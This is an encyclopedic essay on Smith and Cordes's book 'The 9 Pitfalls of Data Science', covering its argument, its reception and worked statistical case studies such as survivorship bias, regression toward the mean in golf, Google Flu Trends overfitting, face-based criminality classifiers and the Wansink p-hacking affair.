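# "The 9 Pitfalls of Data Science" by Gary Smith and Jay Cordes (2019)

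## The book, its argument and its reception

*The 9 Pitfalls of Data Science*, by the economist Gary Smith and the data scientist Jay Cordes, is a book for general readers that Oxford University Press published in July 2019. Data science is the work of drawing conclusions and predictions from large collections of data, usually with computers. By the time the book came out, companies and governments were using it to screen job applicants, price insurance, approve loans and inform prison sentences. Smith and Cordes think that much of this work goes wrong in one of nine ways. They give each a chapter and explain them mostly through stories. The argument behind all nine is that people and computers easily find patterns in data, but a pattern alone does not show whether it means anything.

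### The authors and their other books

Smith, born in 1945, is the Fletcher Jones Professor of Economics at Pomona College in California. He earned his doctorate at Yale and taught there for seven years. Much of his research is on stock market anomalies and the misuse of statistics. Before *The 9 Pitfalls*, he had written popular books on both subjects, including *Standard Deviations*, about how people lie with statistics, and *What the Luck?*, about the role of chance in everyday life. Smith says he has now written 21 books and more than 100 academic papers.

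Cordes studied mathematics at Pomona, worked as a software developer and data analyst, and later took a master's degree in information and data science at the University of California, Berkeley. He was also an adviser and sparring partner for the poker program that won a computer poker world championship in 2007, which helps explain why the book discusses poker so much. According to Claremont McKenna College, where he gave a talk, he wanted to steer future data scientists away from the pitfalls he had seen in the corporate world.

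Before *The 9 Pitfalls*, Smith wrote *The AI Delusion* (2018) alone. The notice for a talk he gave that September, Claremont McKenna College's *The AI Delusion* (2018), described its thesis as being that the real danger "is not that computers are smarter than us, but that we think" they are, and so let them make important decisions. *The 9 Pitfalls* repeats that complaint and also criticises human analysts. Smith and Cordes then wrote *The Phantom Pattern Problem*, which appeared in October 2020 and concentrates on one theme of the earlier book. Mind Matters' *New Book Outlines the Perils of Big (Meaningless) Data* (2020) summarised their view as being that people assume every pattern is significant, while artificial intelligence cannot grasp the meaning of any pattern. Smith returned to the subject in *Distrust* (2023). These books overlap a good deal.

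### The nine pitfalls

The chapters run in this order:

1. Using Bad Data: drawing conclusions from data that are incomplete, hand-picked or misleadingly graphed.
2. Putting Data Before Theory: looking for patterns first and for reasons afterwards, if at all.
3. Worshiping Math: trusting a mathematical model without asking whether its assumptions are realistic.
4. Worshiping Computers: trusting an answer because a machine produced it.
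5. Torturing Data: reworking data until they yield a result that someone can publish.
6. Fooling Yourself: believing what one had hoped to find.
7. Confusing Correlation with Causation: taking two things that move together for cause and effect.
8. Being Surprised by Regression Toward the Mean: hunting for a special explanation when an extreme result, which owed something to luck, gives way to a more ordinary one.
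9. Doing Harm: using data and algorithms in ways that injure people.

A tenth chapter is a case study of the Great Recession.

The nine pitfalls overlap. Someone who tortures data has usually put data before theory, and has often fooled himself too. Most working data scientists would call the book's main concern overfitting, which means fitting a model to the accidents of one dataset so that it predicts new data badly. Overfitting has no chapter of its own, but the chapter on worshiping math includes examples.

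In Mind Matters' *Which Career-Limiting Data Mistake Are YOU Most at Risk For?* (2020), an interviewer asked Smith to rank the nine pitfalls. He called putting data before theory the most dangerous for public policy, confusing correlation with causation the easiest for an ordinary person to fall into, and regression toward the mean the hardest to spot. He chose worshiping math for the "serious nerd" the interviewer asked about.

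### Why a pattern is not enough

The book makes its central argument in the chapter on the second pitfall, *Putting Data Before Theory*. It uses "theory" to mean a reason stated in advance for expecting a pattern to hold, even one as simple as "people buy more umbrellas when it rains." It uses "data mining" to mean searching for patterns without first stating what one expects to find, though many practitioners use the phrase more neutrally, for any analysis of large datasets. The chapter's abstract contrasts data mining, which starts with the data, with the scientific method, in which a researcher starts with a plausible theory and collects reliable data to test it.

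Two numbers, the correlation and the p-value, are commonly used to describe the results of such a search. A correlation runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation. Smith's example in the interview was a correlation of 0.99 between annual beer sales in the United States and the number of marriages, which nobody takes as evidence that beer sales cause marriages. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if chance alone were at work. A fair coin has a 2 in 1,024 chance of landing the same way up in all of ten flips, so the p-value for that result is about 0.002. Many fields treat a p-value below 0.05 as "statistically significant".

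That threshold makes sense for someone who asks one question but fails badly for someone who asks a hundred. Smith demonstrated this in *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think* (2019), a post on the Oxford University Press blog. He described inventing 1,000 people, half of whom had suffered heart attacks, and using a random number generator to give each of them a level of spending in 100 categories. The data contained no real relationship between spending and heart attacks, yet the people without heart attacks had "spent" more on small appliances and on household paper products.

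The arithmetic shows why something of the kind was bound to happen. With a threshold of 0.05, each category has a one in twenty chance of passing by luck, so 100 independent categories should give about five false discoveries. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent. Smith makes the same point with coins: in ten flips of a fair coin there is a 46 per cent chance of a streak of four or more heads or tails. (Between ten flips there are nine places where a flip either repeats the last one or does not, hence 512 equally likely sequences, and 238 of them contain three repeats in a row.)

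The authors conclude from this, in the chapter abstract, that patterns are "inevitable and therefore meaningless", and that data mining usually discovers noise. The first conclusion does not follow. If patterns are inevitable, merely finding one is not evidence of anything, but some patterns can still be meaningful, because real data, unlike Smith's random numbers, contain genuine relations as well as accidental ones. The argument supports a weaker but still important conclusion, that the searcher needs something besides the pattern to tell the two apart.

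Smith and Cordes want researchers to start with a theory. A theory helps in two ways. It reduces the number of attempts, since a researcher who names one category beforehand has a 5 per cent chance of a false discovery instead of 99.4 per cent. It also improves the quality of the candidates. Suppose that one in a hundred of the patterns a data miner tries is real, and that a test passes 80 per cent of real patterns and 5 per cent of spurious ones. Out of 1,000 patterns, the test passes 8 real ones and about 50 spurious ones, so roughly 14 per cent of the discoveries are genuine. Now suppose that sensible theories have narrowed the field until half the candidates are real. The same test passes 400 real patterns and 25 spurious ones, so 94 per cent of the discoveries are genuine. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much a theory can improve the results before anyone looks at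 the data, provided the theory is a good one.

Analysts can also guard against accidental patterns without a theory, by checking whether an unexpected pattern turns up again in fresh data. Most accidental patterns will fail that test. Cordes would be unlikely to object. In the abstract of a talk at the University of California, Riverside, *Putting the 'Science' Into Data Science*, he asked analysts to make predictions and test them rigorously, and warned about the "silent evidence of failures", the many unreported failed attempts that make a lucky success look more impressive than it is. But fresh data from the same time and place can only show that a pattern holds there. It is much harder to judge whether the pattern will last when circumstances change without a reason for it, and this seems to be the most defensible form of the book's argument.

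Computers enter the argument because of who does the judging. A model, for present purposes, is a set of equations or rules that turns information into an estimate or a prediction. A black box is a model whose users cannot see how it reaches its output. A person who reads that paper towels protect against heart attacks will scoff, Smith wrote in the blog post, whereas a computer has no idea what a heart attack or a paper towel is. If the algorithm is a black box, the person never gets the opportunity to scoff. His business example is a company that tested several background colours for its web page in nearly 100 countries, found that teal did best in Britain, and changed the British page from blue to teal. Sales went down. Some colour was certain to come out ahead somewhere, so the original finding was worth very little. (By the book's own standards one fall in sales after one change is not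 worth much either.)

The book's claim that computers lack understanding is now dated. As evidence, Smith offered sentences such as "I can't cut that tree down with that axe; it is too small", where a reader must work out what "it" refers to. In 2019 he could call these very difficult for computers, but current language models handle them routinely. They would also flag as doubtful the claim that paper towels prevent heart attacks. The statistical argument still holds, because it depends on how many patterns are tried, regardless of whether a person or a computer tries them.

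### Reception

The book won a 2020 PROSE Award in the category Popular Science & Popular Mathematics. The Association of American Publishers, a trade body, gives the award, as Salon's *Gary N. Smith* states; Mind Matters wrongly credited it to Publishers' Weekly. *Caitlyn Collins announced as a 2020 Prose Awards winner*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reported that 19 judges chose 49 category winners from 157 finalists and more than 630 entries. PROSE Awards' *2020 award winners* (2020), the official list, includes the book among the category winners but not among the higher awards for excellence, where the prize for physical sciences and mathematics went to Philip Ording's *99 Variations on a Proof*. The award is some evidence of the book's quality as popular science, but little evidence that its cases are accurate.

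The publisher also printed a page of endorsements. John Ioannidis of Stanford, well known for criticizing unreliable medical research, praised Smith and Cordes's talent for showing how easily spurious data fool people. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the advice practical and easy to digest. Avi Goldfarb, co-author of *Prediction Machines*, recommended the book to businesses, and the mathematician Arthur Benjamin called it the modern version of *How to Lie with Statistics*, Darrell Huff's 1954 classic.

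Publishers solicit such praise to sell books and don't print the unfavourable replies, which is an example of silent evidence. Some of the endorsers also had connections to the authors or the book. Robert Marks, who said he read it in two sittings, directed the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, and by February 2020 Mind Matters was describing Smith as a fellow of that centre. Benjamin teaches at Harvey Mudd College, where Smith earned his first degree. Ioannidis appears in the book as an early critic of the blood-testing company Theranos. The praise may still be sincere, but it is not independent assessment.

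Christian Robert, a statistician at Université Paris-Dauphine and the University of Warwick, wrote an independent review of the book for *Chance*, the American Statistical Association's magazine (*Book Reviews 33.1*). He was mostly unimpressed. He found a lot of anecdote and "small talk", and a sequence of examples of bad statistics "with little to say about how to spot such misuses". He found many of the examples standard and some very American. He enjoyed the closing chapter on the financial crisis, although he noted that it came after the facts, and he welcomed the warnings about black-box predictions of reoffending and about ancestry tests. The review is short and goes through the chapters quickly.

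Still, the complaint about spotting misuse matters because Smith and Cordes set out to teach that skill. "Anyone can learn to distinguish between good data science and nonsense," they write in the abstract of *The 9 Pitfalls of Data Science*, and they are confident that readers will learn to avoid being duped. In the introduction they contrast data scientists with "data clowns" and explain that they chose enduring principles over equations and technical tips. A reader who wants a procedure for catching a bad analysis will therefore find fairly little, which is more or less what they intended. D. Alex Hughes, who teaches at Berkeley's School of Information, took the opposite view from Robert, writing in his endorsement that the book presents itself as fables but that a coherent scientific approach emerges from them. Both descriptions can be right, because the stories do converge on a rule,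 which is to ask what reason anyone had to expect the result before seeing it. The rule is harder to apply than it sounds because people easily invent reasons afterwards and forget that they did so.

There are few other signed reviews by specialists. On Goodreads, where ordinary readers rate books, it has 15 ratings, ten of them four or five stars, and a handful of short comments. One reader, signing as Stijn, summarised the nine pitfalls as advice to have a theory before looking for proof, and complained that the authors do not address "what happens if your theory is nonsense to start with". That is a good objection, since the calculation above gives such a favourable result only when the theories are good. Cordes presented the book's message to students in talks at Riverside and Claremont McKenna, but there is little evidence of how widely lecturers have adopted the book itself.

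## Bad data, false causes and the effects of luck

Even when analysts have not gone searching for patterns, having a reason to expect a certain result can help them notice a fault in the data. Smith and Cordes give an example in their first chapter, from a study of which patients return to hospital after treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the records of 7,119 patients at a Chicago hospital, higher blood pH went with more readmissions, with a correlation of 0.96.

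Patients with the lowest blood pH seemed to come back to hospital less often, but a doctor saw that this was the wrong way round. Healthy blood has a pH of about 7.4, and severe sepsis tends to make it more acidic, which lowers the pH. The patients with the lowest pH are therefore the sickest and should come back more often. The pattern appeared because the records included patients who had died in hospital and could not return. When the team removed those patients, the relation reversed.

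Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 of 1,000 patients with low pH die and 30 per cent of the 600 survivors, or 180, are readmitted. Of another 1,000 patients with normal pH, 20 die and 20 per cent of the 980 survivors, or 196, are readmitted. The sicker group has a lower readmission rate as a share of all patients, including those who died (18 per cent against 19.6), but a higher rate among survivors (30 per cent against 20).

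The numbers alone would not have alerted the analysts to the error. The sample was large, the relation was strong, and new records from the same hospital would have confirmed it because they too would have included patients who died. The result contradicted what the doctor expected, but nobody needs a medical degree to ask which patients were able to come back. The study described in Cleveland Clinic's *Study finds strikingly high 30 day readmission rates in patients with sepsis* avoids the error by including only patients who survived to discharge. Of those 898,257 patients, one in five returned within 30 days.

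(The 0.96 itself needs care. A patient either returns or does not, and a yes-or-no outcome can hardly follow a straight line that closely across thousands of people. The figure presumably compares average readmission rates for bands of pH, and averaging hides most of the variation between individuals.)

### The planes that did not return

Removing the dead was right because the question was about people who go home, but for other questions it would be a mistake. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough to be observed. The standard example comes from the Second World War, when the statistician Abraham Wald, working for a research group at Columbia University, studied the damage to bombers that had returned from missions. The armour belongs where these planes have fewer holes than expected from the enemy's fire, not where they have the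 most, because the planes hit in the most vulnerable places did not return.

Wald also worked out how to estimate the danger of a hit from the survivors. In one of his illustrations, 400 planes go out and 380 come back: 320 without a hit, 32 with one, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. Assume that only hits bring planes down and that a plane has the same probability q of surviving each one. The planes that return with one hit are then a fraction q of those that took one, the planes that return with two are a fraction q² of those that took two, and so on. Since 80 of the 400 planes took at least one hit,

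32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80,

which gives q of about 0.85. Each hit had roughly a 15 per cent chance of bringing a plane down. An analyst who looked only at the planes on the airfield would have put that chance at zero. Wald's answer depends on his assumptions, of course, but it at least takes the missing planes into account.

In a generally unfavourable review in Chance, Robert objected that the examples in the book's first chapter are very American and have only one-dimensional outcomes. They are very American, but this does little harm because the arithmetic is the same everywhere. The objection about outcomes is more serious, because real datasets usually involve several. The sepsis case partly answers it, since patients could die as well as return, and the analysts went wrong by treating the problem as if it had only one outcome.

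### Why small groups come out on top

Complete data can mislead too, when the groups being compared differ in size. Smith and Cordes randomly assigned 537 NBA basketball players to 100 imaginary teams. In all ten performance categories they examined, the top ten teams were smaller than average. Small teams had no advantage in talent or training, because the players had been assigned at random.

The explanation is the standard error, which measures how far a group's average typically strays from the average of the population it came from:

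standard error = σ / √n.

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ, and n is the number of people in the group. If σ is 6 points per game, the standard error is 3 points for a team of four and 2 points for a team of nine. A gap of 6 points between a team's average and the league's is then two standard errors for the small team and three for the large one. If the averages follow a bell curve, about one small team in 44 and one large team in 740 will average at least 6 points above the league.

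The worst teams should be small for the same reason, so checking both ends of a ranking is a quick way to catch the mistake. Washington Monthly's *Why the best performing schools are small schools* (2013) applied the point to education. Average test scores are more likely to be very high or very low in schools of 50 pupils than in schools of 500, because the formula gives the smaller schools a standard error about 3.2 times as large. Someone who studied only the best schools might conclude that small schools teach better and spend a lot of money splitting up large ones.

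The basketball demonstration is a little less impressive than ten results out of ten suggests. The ten categories are not independent tests, because they all came from one random assignment and a player who spends more time on court tends to have higher totals in most of them. The formula would hold even without this evidence.

### Beer, marriages and causes

Even with complete data and a large sample, a correlation does not show what would happen if someone intervened. The correlation of 0.99 between beer sales and marriages, from Smith's interview with Mind Matters, is an extreme example. Neither has to cause the other, because a growing population buys more beer and holds more weddings. If beer sales and weddings per person stayed constant, both totals would rise and fall in exact proportion to the population, and their correlation would be 1.

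Population is a common cause here because it drives both quantities, which makes them move together. An analyst can check for this by dividing both totals by the population and seeing whether the rates still move together. Such checks work only for common causes that the analyst has thought of and can measure. The correlation also depends on the years chosen. The annual number of American marriages peaked in the 1980s and later fell while the population kept growing, so a correlation of 0.99 is unlikely to hold over every period.

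In reverse causation, one quantity does affect the other, but in the opposite direction from the one the analyst supposes. A later case comes close to this. Hospitals use commercial software meant to warn doctors early that a patient has sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reported that, in a test, one such program was no more accurate than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received treatments or medical tests. A likely explanation is that doctors order tests and start treatment because they already suspect sepsis. The orders do go with the disease, but a warning based on them comes after the doctor already suspects it.

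Robert thought the first example in the book's chapter on causation is really about confusing conditionals, or mistaking the share of A that are B for the share of B that are A. For example, nearly all professional basketball players are tall, but very few tall people are professional basketball players. The distinction matters because counting the right group corrects a confused conditional but can't show which of two things causes the other.

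A randomised trial can show whether one thing causes another. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether each of 2,000 patients receives a new drug or the usual care. Older patients, poorer patients and patients with some unmeasured trait all have the same chance of landing in either group, so in large groups such differences nearly cancel out. Common causes, including unknown ones, are therefore unlikely to explain a difference in outcomes. Reverse causation can't explain it either, because the patient's illness had no influence on the choice of treatment. The difference in outcomes is then the effect of the drug plus some luck, and the standard error measures how much luck to expect.

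Random groups have to be large, though. Smith and Cordes's basketball teams were random groups of about five players each, and they still differed. Survivorship bias can also return if patients drop out and the researchers count only those who finish. And nobody can run a trial on some questions, such as how national beer sales and marriages are related.

### Regression toward the mean

Trials also protect against the mistake of finding a cause for a change that luck alone can produce. Smith gave three examples in the Mind Matters interview. A golfer wins the British Open and loses the next tournament, and people say he lost focus. The student with the highest test score does worse on the next test, and people assume she didn't study. A patient with a worrying result looks better a month later, and the doctor credits the treatment. In each case someone has picked out an extreme result, which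 probably owed something to luck that is unlikely to recur.

For two tests with the same average and the same spread, the expected size of the effect is

expected next score = mean + r × (score − mean),

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the mean is 500 and r is 0.8, a student who scores 700 can expect 500 + 0.8 × 200 = 660 next time. One way to see why is to think of each score as ability plus luck. A correlation of 0.8 then means that ability accounts for four fifths of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and luck for one fifth. Students who score 700 are on average both able and lucky, and only the ability carries over.

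The 660 is an average, so individual students' scores will vary around it. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, about a quarter of the students who scored 700 will score even higher on the second test. The formula doesn't imply that the class is getting worse, because students who score 700 on the second test had, on average, scored 660 on the first. The scores of the whole class are as spread out as before, but different students are at the extremes.

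According to Robert, the book could have presented "much-worse abuses of regression" than it does. He did not name any, but they are easy to find. For example, a town puts speed cameras at the junctions that had the most accidents last year, accidents there fall, and the council credits the cameras with the whole fall, though some of it would have happened anyway. Smith's patient is another example, since a useless treatment given to people at their worst will usually appear to work. A control group solves the problem because untreated patients who started equally ill will regress just as far. Robert's objection is fair, because sporting examples make regression easy to grasp but give little sense of the harm that overlooking it can do.

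### The evidence from the Masters

Golf has the advantage of repeated measurements under similar conditions. The Masters tournament takes place on the same course every year. Smith and Cordes compared the 2017 and 2018 scores of 27 players and found a correlation of only 0.14, which suggests that luck plays a large part.

But 27 players is a small sample. The 95 per cent interval for that correlation, meaning the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.25 to 0.49, which includes both no relation and a fairly strong one. The book's warning about small samples therefore applies to its own example. In *Luck Run Amok*, Smith (2026) made the same comparison for 2025 and 2026 and got 0.39 for 32 golfers, with an interval of about 0.05 to 0.65. Even if the true correlation had not changed, the correlations from two samples of this size would differ by at least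 that much about a third of the time.

Smith also counts it as evidence of luck that only 32 golfers made the cut in both years, out of 53 in the first and 54 in the second. (The cut comes after two of the four rounds and eliminates roughly half the field.) It is hard to conclude much from this without knowing how many of the others were invited in both years, since some may not have played in one of them.

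The choice of players also lowers the correlation. *Golf scoring as a measurement problem* (Gelman, 2008) passes on an analysis by Eric Loken, who pointed out that a golf tournament looks like a terribly unreliable test because the best golfers in the world differ so little in ability. *Luck and Skill in Tournament Golf* (Stigler and Stigler, 2018) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which 156 clones of the best golfer in the world play a tournament. Luck would decide everything, however well the clones played. *The relative roles of skill and luck within 11 different golfer populations* (Rendleman, 2020) found the same tendency in real scores, with luck mattering more among highly skilled golfers than among weaker ones.

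Stigler and Stigler had much better data than 27 pairs of scores. They analysed all four men's majors from 1994 to 2015 and treated each score as the sum of the day's average, the player's lasting skill and that round's luck. For the Masters, the variance of skill among all entrants averaged 3.02 and the variance of luck 8.50 per round. Over four rounds luck partly cancels out while skill accumulates, so the variance due to skill becomes 1.42 times the variance due to luck.

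Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.59 between two years' totals if every entrant played all four rounds and nobody's skill changed. Among golfers who make the cut both years, the correlation falls to roughly 0.4, assuming scores follow a bell curve and half the field misses the cut each year. That is close to Smith's later result and inside the interval around the book's 0.14. The book's figure is therefore probably too low even for this select group, and it is weak evidence about golfers in general.

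The same caution applies to the correlation of −0.10 between third-round and fourth-round scores at the 2024 Masters, which Smith called essentially random in *What the Luck?* (Mind Matters, 2024). With about 50 golfers, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.37 to 0.18. The correlation comes from one pair of rounds in one year, and Stigler and Stigler's much longer record shows that skill does persist.

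Smith's broader conclusion, that the winner of a major is often not the best golfer, holds up well. In Stigler and Stigler's model, the most skilful entrant in a typical major wins about 16 per cent of the time. An advantage of one stroke per round over the next best player, which is large at this level, raises that to about 31 per cent. However, Connolly and Rendleman estimate in *What It Takes* that Tiger Woods, alone among players on the PGA Tour, the main American professional circuit, could have won events between 2003 and 2009 just by playing his normal game.

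Greg Norman's collapse in the 1996 Masters prompted Stigler and Stigler's study. He led by six strokes going into the last round and lost by five, and the *Chicago Tribune* ran the headline "Norman Gags". He had taken 132 strokes over the first two rounds, when the field averaged 147.8. The average for the last two rounds was 149.7 and the estimated correlation between the two halves was 0.459, so the regression formula predicts 149.7 + 0.459 × (132 − 147.8), or about 142.5. Norman took 149. Regression toward the mean explains some of his decline but leaves 6.5 strokes unexplained, enough to have cost him the title. Stigler and Stigler call the evidence for choking suggestive but not compelling. By their estimates, about one golfer in ten with such a start would finish at least that badly without choking.

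## Searching data for patterns without a theory

A doctor caught the error in the sepsis records because the result contradicted medical knowledge. Analysts who search data without expecting anything in particular have no such check. Smith and Cordes discuss this kind of search in the chapters on putting data before theory, torturing data and fooling yourself. The introduction mentions attempts to price car insurance from Facebook posts and to predict share prices from tweets.

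Smith searched 100 categories of random spending data, but a much smaller search can also turn up false patterns. With 20 independent tests of pure noise, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent.

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025 and brings the chance of any false discovery back to about 5 per cent. But readers can apply the correction only if they know how many tests were run. P-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting only those with a p-value low enough to publish, hides that number. A paper that reports one p-value of 0.03 and omits 19 non-significant results looks the same as one based on a single test.

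### Overfitting

Searching among models causes similar trouble. Suppose a café's underlying sales grow by 10 cups a week, from 10 in the first week to 50 in the fifth, but luck adds or removes a cup or two each week, so the owner records 12, 19, 31, 38 and 52. The best straight line misses every point, by 2.3 cups at most, and predicts 60 cups for week six. A fourth-degree polynomial, a curve with five adjustable numbers, passes through all five points exactly but predicts 107 cups for week six.

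Because the curve follows the luck as well as the trend, it fits the past perfectly but predicts badly. This is called overfitting. Analysts usually guard against it by setting some data aside while they build a model, then testing the model on that held-out data. If the owner had built both models on the first five weeks, sales of about 60 in week six would have shown immediately that the curve predicts badly. However, held-out data becomes a weaker test the more it is reused. Someone who tries a thousand curves and keeps the one that does best on week six has fitted the curve to that week too, so week six is no longer an independent test.

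### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was a service that estimated current flu levels from Google searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, already published the share of doctor visits that involved flu-like symptoms, but one or two weeks late. Google hoped to provide the same figure within about a day.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues explained the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They compared the weekly frequency of each of the 50 million most common search queries in the United States with the CDC's figures for nine regions between September 2003 and March 2007. They did not filter the queries by subject, and the method required no knowledge of influenza. They scored each query by how well it predicted the figures for weeks left out of the fitting. They then combined the top-scoring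 queries in groups of different sizes and found that the top 45 together gave the most accurate predictions.

All 45 queries concerned flu or related illnesses and remedies, but 19 of the next 55 had nothing to do with flu. The top 100 included "high school basketball" and "oscar nominations", which relate to events that happen in winter, when flu is also common. The model got sharply worse after "oscar nominations", query 81, was added.

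Lazer (2014) and three colleagues, in *The Parable of Google Flu*, saw this as a warning of overfitting, since Google had searched 50 million terms to fit only 1,152 data points. They are right about the danger, but luck of the coin-tossing kind can't have been the main problem. If the 128 weeks in each region had been independent, the best of 50 million random series would typically have reached a correlation of about 0.46 with the flu figures for a region. The finished model averaged 0.90. The weeks were not independent, of course. They covered only four winters, and anything that rises every winter will match flu quite well. (Lazer's team also wrote that the developers had weeded out terms such as basketball ad hoc. Ginsberg's paper describes an automatic cut-off at 45 terms instead.)

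The model then passed a proper test on 42 later weeks of data that the team had not used in any earlier step. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. This is presumably the source of the claim, which Smith repeated to Mind Matters, that Google reported its model to be 97.5 per cent accurate. But correlation doesn't measure accuracy, since a model whose estimates were always double the true figures would have a correlation of 1.

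Smith went on to say that Google Flu overestimated the number of cases in 100 of the next 108 weeks, by an average of nearly 100 per cent. The count is correct, but the 108 weeks that Lazer and his colleagues examined ran from August 2011 to September 2013, beginning two and a half years after the paper appeared in print. Google had also revised the model in 2009, so the count does not apply to the original version. According to Mind Matters, the estimates averaged close to double the actual number of cases, whereas Lazer's article says they were more than 50 per cent too high in the 2011–12 season and more than double the CDC's figure in the following season.

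The original model also completely missed the swine flu pandemic of 2009, which began outside the usual flu season. Lazer and his colleagues called it "part flu detector, part winter detector". A winter detector does well in an ordinary winter, so testing the model on the held-out weeks, which ran from March 2007 to May 2008 and included no pandemic, could not have revealed this problem.

Google's revised model used about 160 search terms, after the company removed those related to complications of flu and to general interest in it (Santillana 2014). It is less certain why the model then overestimated flu for two years. A media panic may explain some of the excess in the 2012–13 season, but hardly all of it. Lazer's team thought that Google's changes to its search engine were a more likely cause. The company reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in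 February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". These changes could have led more people to search for flu remedies even if no more of them were ill.

Smith and Cordes can fairly use the case as a warning, but it does not show that the search data were worthless. Lazer and his colleagues compared three ways of estimating current flu levels. The average error was 0.486 for Google Flu Trends, 0.311 for a projection from the CDC's delayed figures and 0.232 for a combination of the two. Google's estimates were less accurate than the projection, but combining them with it cut the projection's error by a quarter, which a meaningless pattern could not have done.

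### Criminals' faces

In the same interview, Smith's example of blind faith in data mining was a study in which two researchers in China reported that a computer could identify criminals from their faces with 89.5 per cent accuracy. He quoted a blogger who asked what harm it would do to put people who look like criminals in an internment camp.

Wu and Zhang (2016) reprinted the study with a defence of it in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They had collected identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, of whom 730 were in the criminal group. Their best classifier, a neural network, was right 89.51 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for calling every man innocent. Their "gut feeling" had been that the experiment would refute the old belief that faces reveal character.

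The police supplied or published all the photographs of criminals, while a program gathered those of non-criminals from the internet. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore separate the groups, even if it had nothing to do with crime. In addition, 330 of the people counted as criminals were only wanted suspects.

Wu and Zhang checked for overfitting by training their classifiers on nine tenths of the pictures, testing them on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every picture had been used as a test. They also assigned the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" at random, and accuracy dropped to 48 per cent, about what guessing would give. This is good evidence that the classifiers had found a real difference between the groups. But random labels are unrelated to a picture's source as well as to the face in it, so the test can't show which of the two the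 classifiers had used.

Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, showed that differences between photo sources alone can make a classifier look accurate. They took 1,721 police mugshots from one collection and 1,721 ordinary photographs from another, and trained a simple classifier on 60 per cent of them. It was right on 95.86 per cent of the remaining photographs. They then tested it on 689 photographs from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, and it labelled 63 per cent of these people criminals.

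Wu and Zhang had an answer to the suggestion that their classifiers were recognising cameras. They added visual noise to the photographs to mask any trace of the equipment, and the neural network was still 77 per cent accurate. The noise had much less effect on some of their other classifiers, which used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. So cameras probably don't explain the whole result.

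Expression and social class might explain the differences between the two groups' pictures. Most of the non-criminals' pictures came from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents, where people have a reason to look friendly. One of the features that best separated the groups was the angle between lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth, which smiling widens. It was on average 19.6 per cent smaller for the criminals. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the typical non-criminal faces, but did find those faces somewhat more relaxed. Wu and Zhang also admitted that they had been unable to control for social class, and guessed that doing so would reduce accuracy.

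Even if the accuracy were genuine, the classifier would be useless for finding criminals, as Wu and Zhang themselves pointed out. They put China's crime rate at 0.36 per cent and assumed that the classifier flags 89 per cent of criminals and 7 per cent of everyone else. Out of 100,000 men, it would then flag about 320 criminals and 6,975 innocent men, so only 4.4 per cent of the men it flagged would be criminals. Smith's account doesn't mention that Wu and Zhang opposed any practical use of the method.

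The doctor in the sepsis case treated a surprising result as a reason to examine the data. Wu and Zhang were also surprised and examined their data, but they tested mainly for overfitting and camera traces, and the groups differed in other ways. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that journals reject such work when all the pictures with one label come from one source and all those with the other label come from somewhere else, a rule that would have stopped the study. They also describe a better experiment, using pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record.

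### The pizza papers

The book uses Brian Wansink as an example of torturing data. He ran the Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University and became famous for studies of how surroundings affect eating. Unlike Google's engineers, he began with a theory. His lab had charged some diners at an all-you-can-eat Italian buffet $8 and others $4. According to *Pizzagate gets even more ridiculous* (Gelman, 2017), the original hypothesis was that people who paid more would eat more. The data the lab later released suggested the opposite.

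Wansink described what happened next in a blog post meant to praise a hard-working visiting student. Freethought Blogs' *Science, we have a systemic problem* (2017) quotes it at length. He gave the student data from what he called a "failed study which had null results" and told her there had to be something in it to salvage. BuzzFeed later published his emails to her. In passages quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Mindless Researching* (2018), he told her to look for relationships between groups of diners and the number of slices they ate, their trips to the buffet, how full their plates were, and whether they had dessert or ordered a drink. He wrote, "Work hard, squeeze some blood out of this rock."

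With ten groups of diners, those five outcomes would give 50 tests. If the tests were independent and the data were pure noise, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level would be 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 per cent. Tests on the same diners are not independent, so the actual figure would differ, but the student could also get more chances at a significant result by choosing which diners to leave out.

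Four papers on the buffet followed, on taste, satisfaction, regret and the tendency of men to eat more in the company of women. In *Statistical heartburn*, van der Zee, Anaya and Brown (2017) found that none of the papers mentioned sharing data with the others. Two papers reported on 122 diners, one on 105 and one on 95, with explanations that did not add up. The paper on regret examined guilt and overeating, but seems to have excluded everyone who ate more than three slices of pizza. Gelman (2017), in a blog post also titled *Statistical heartburn*, argued that such differences suggested the researchers had chosen exclusions and codings to get p-values below 0.05.

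The three critics also listed about 150 inconsistencies, many of which have little to do with p-hacking. For example, one table gave an average rating of 2.25 for ten diners, which is impossible because the ratings were whole numbers and the average of ten whole numbers can't have more than one decimal place. Errors like this suggest carelessness or worse, and a researcher can make them even when testing a single hypothesis.

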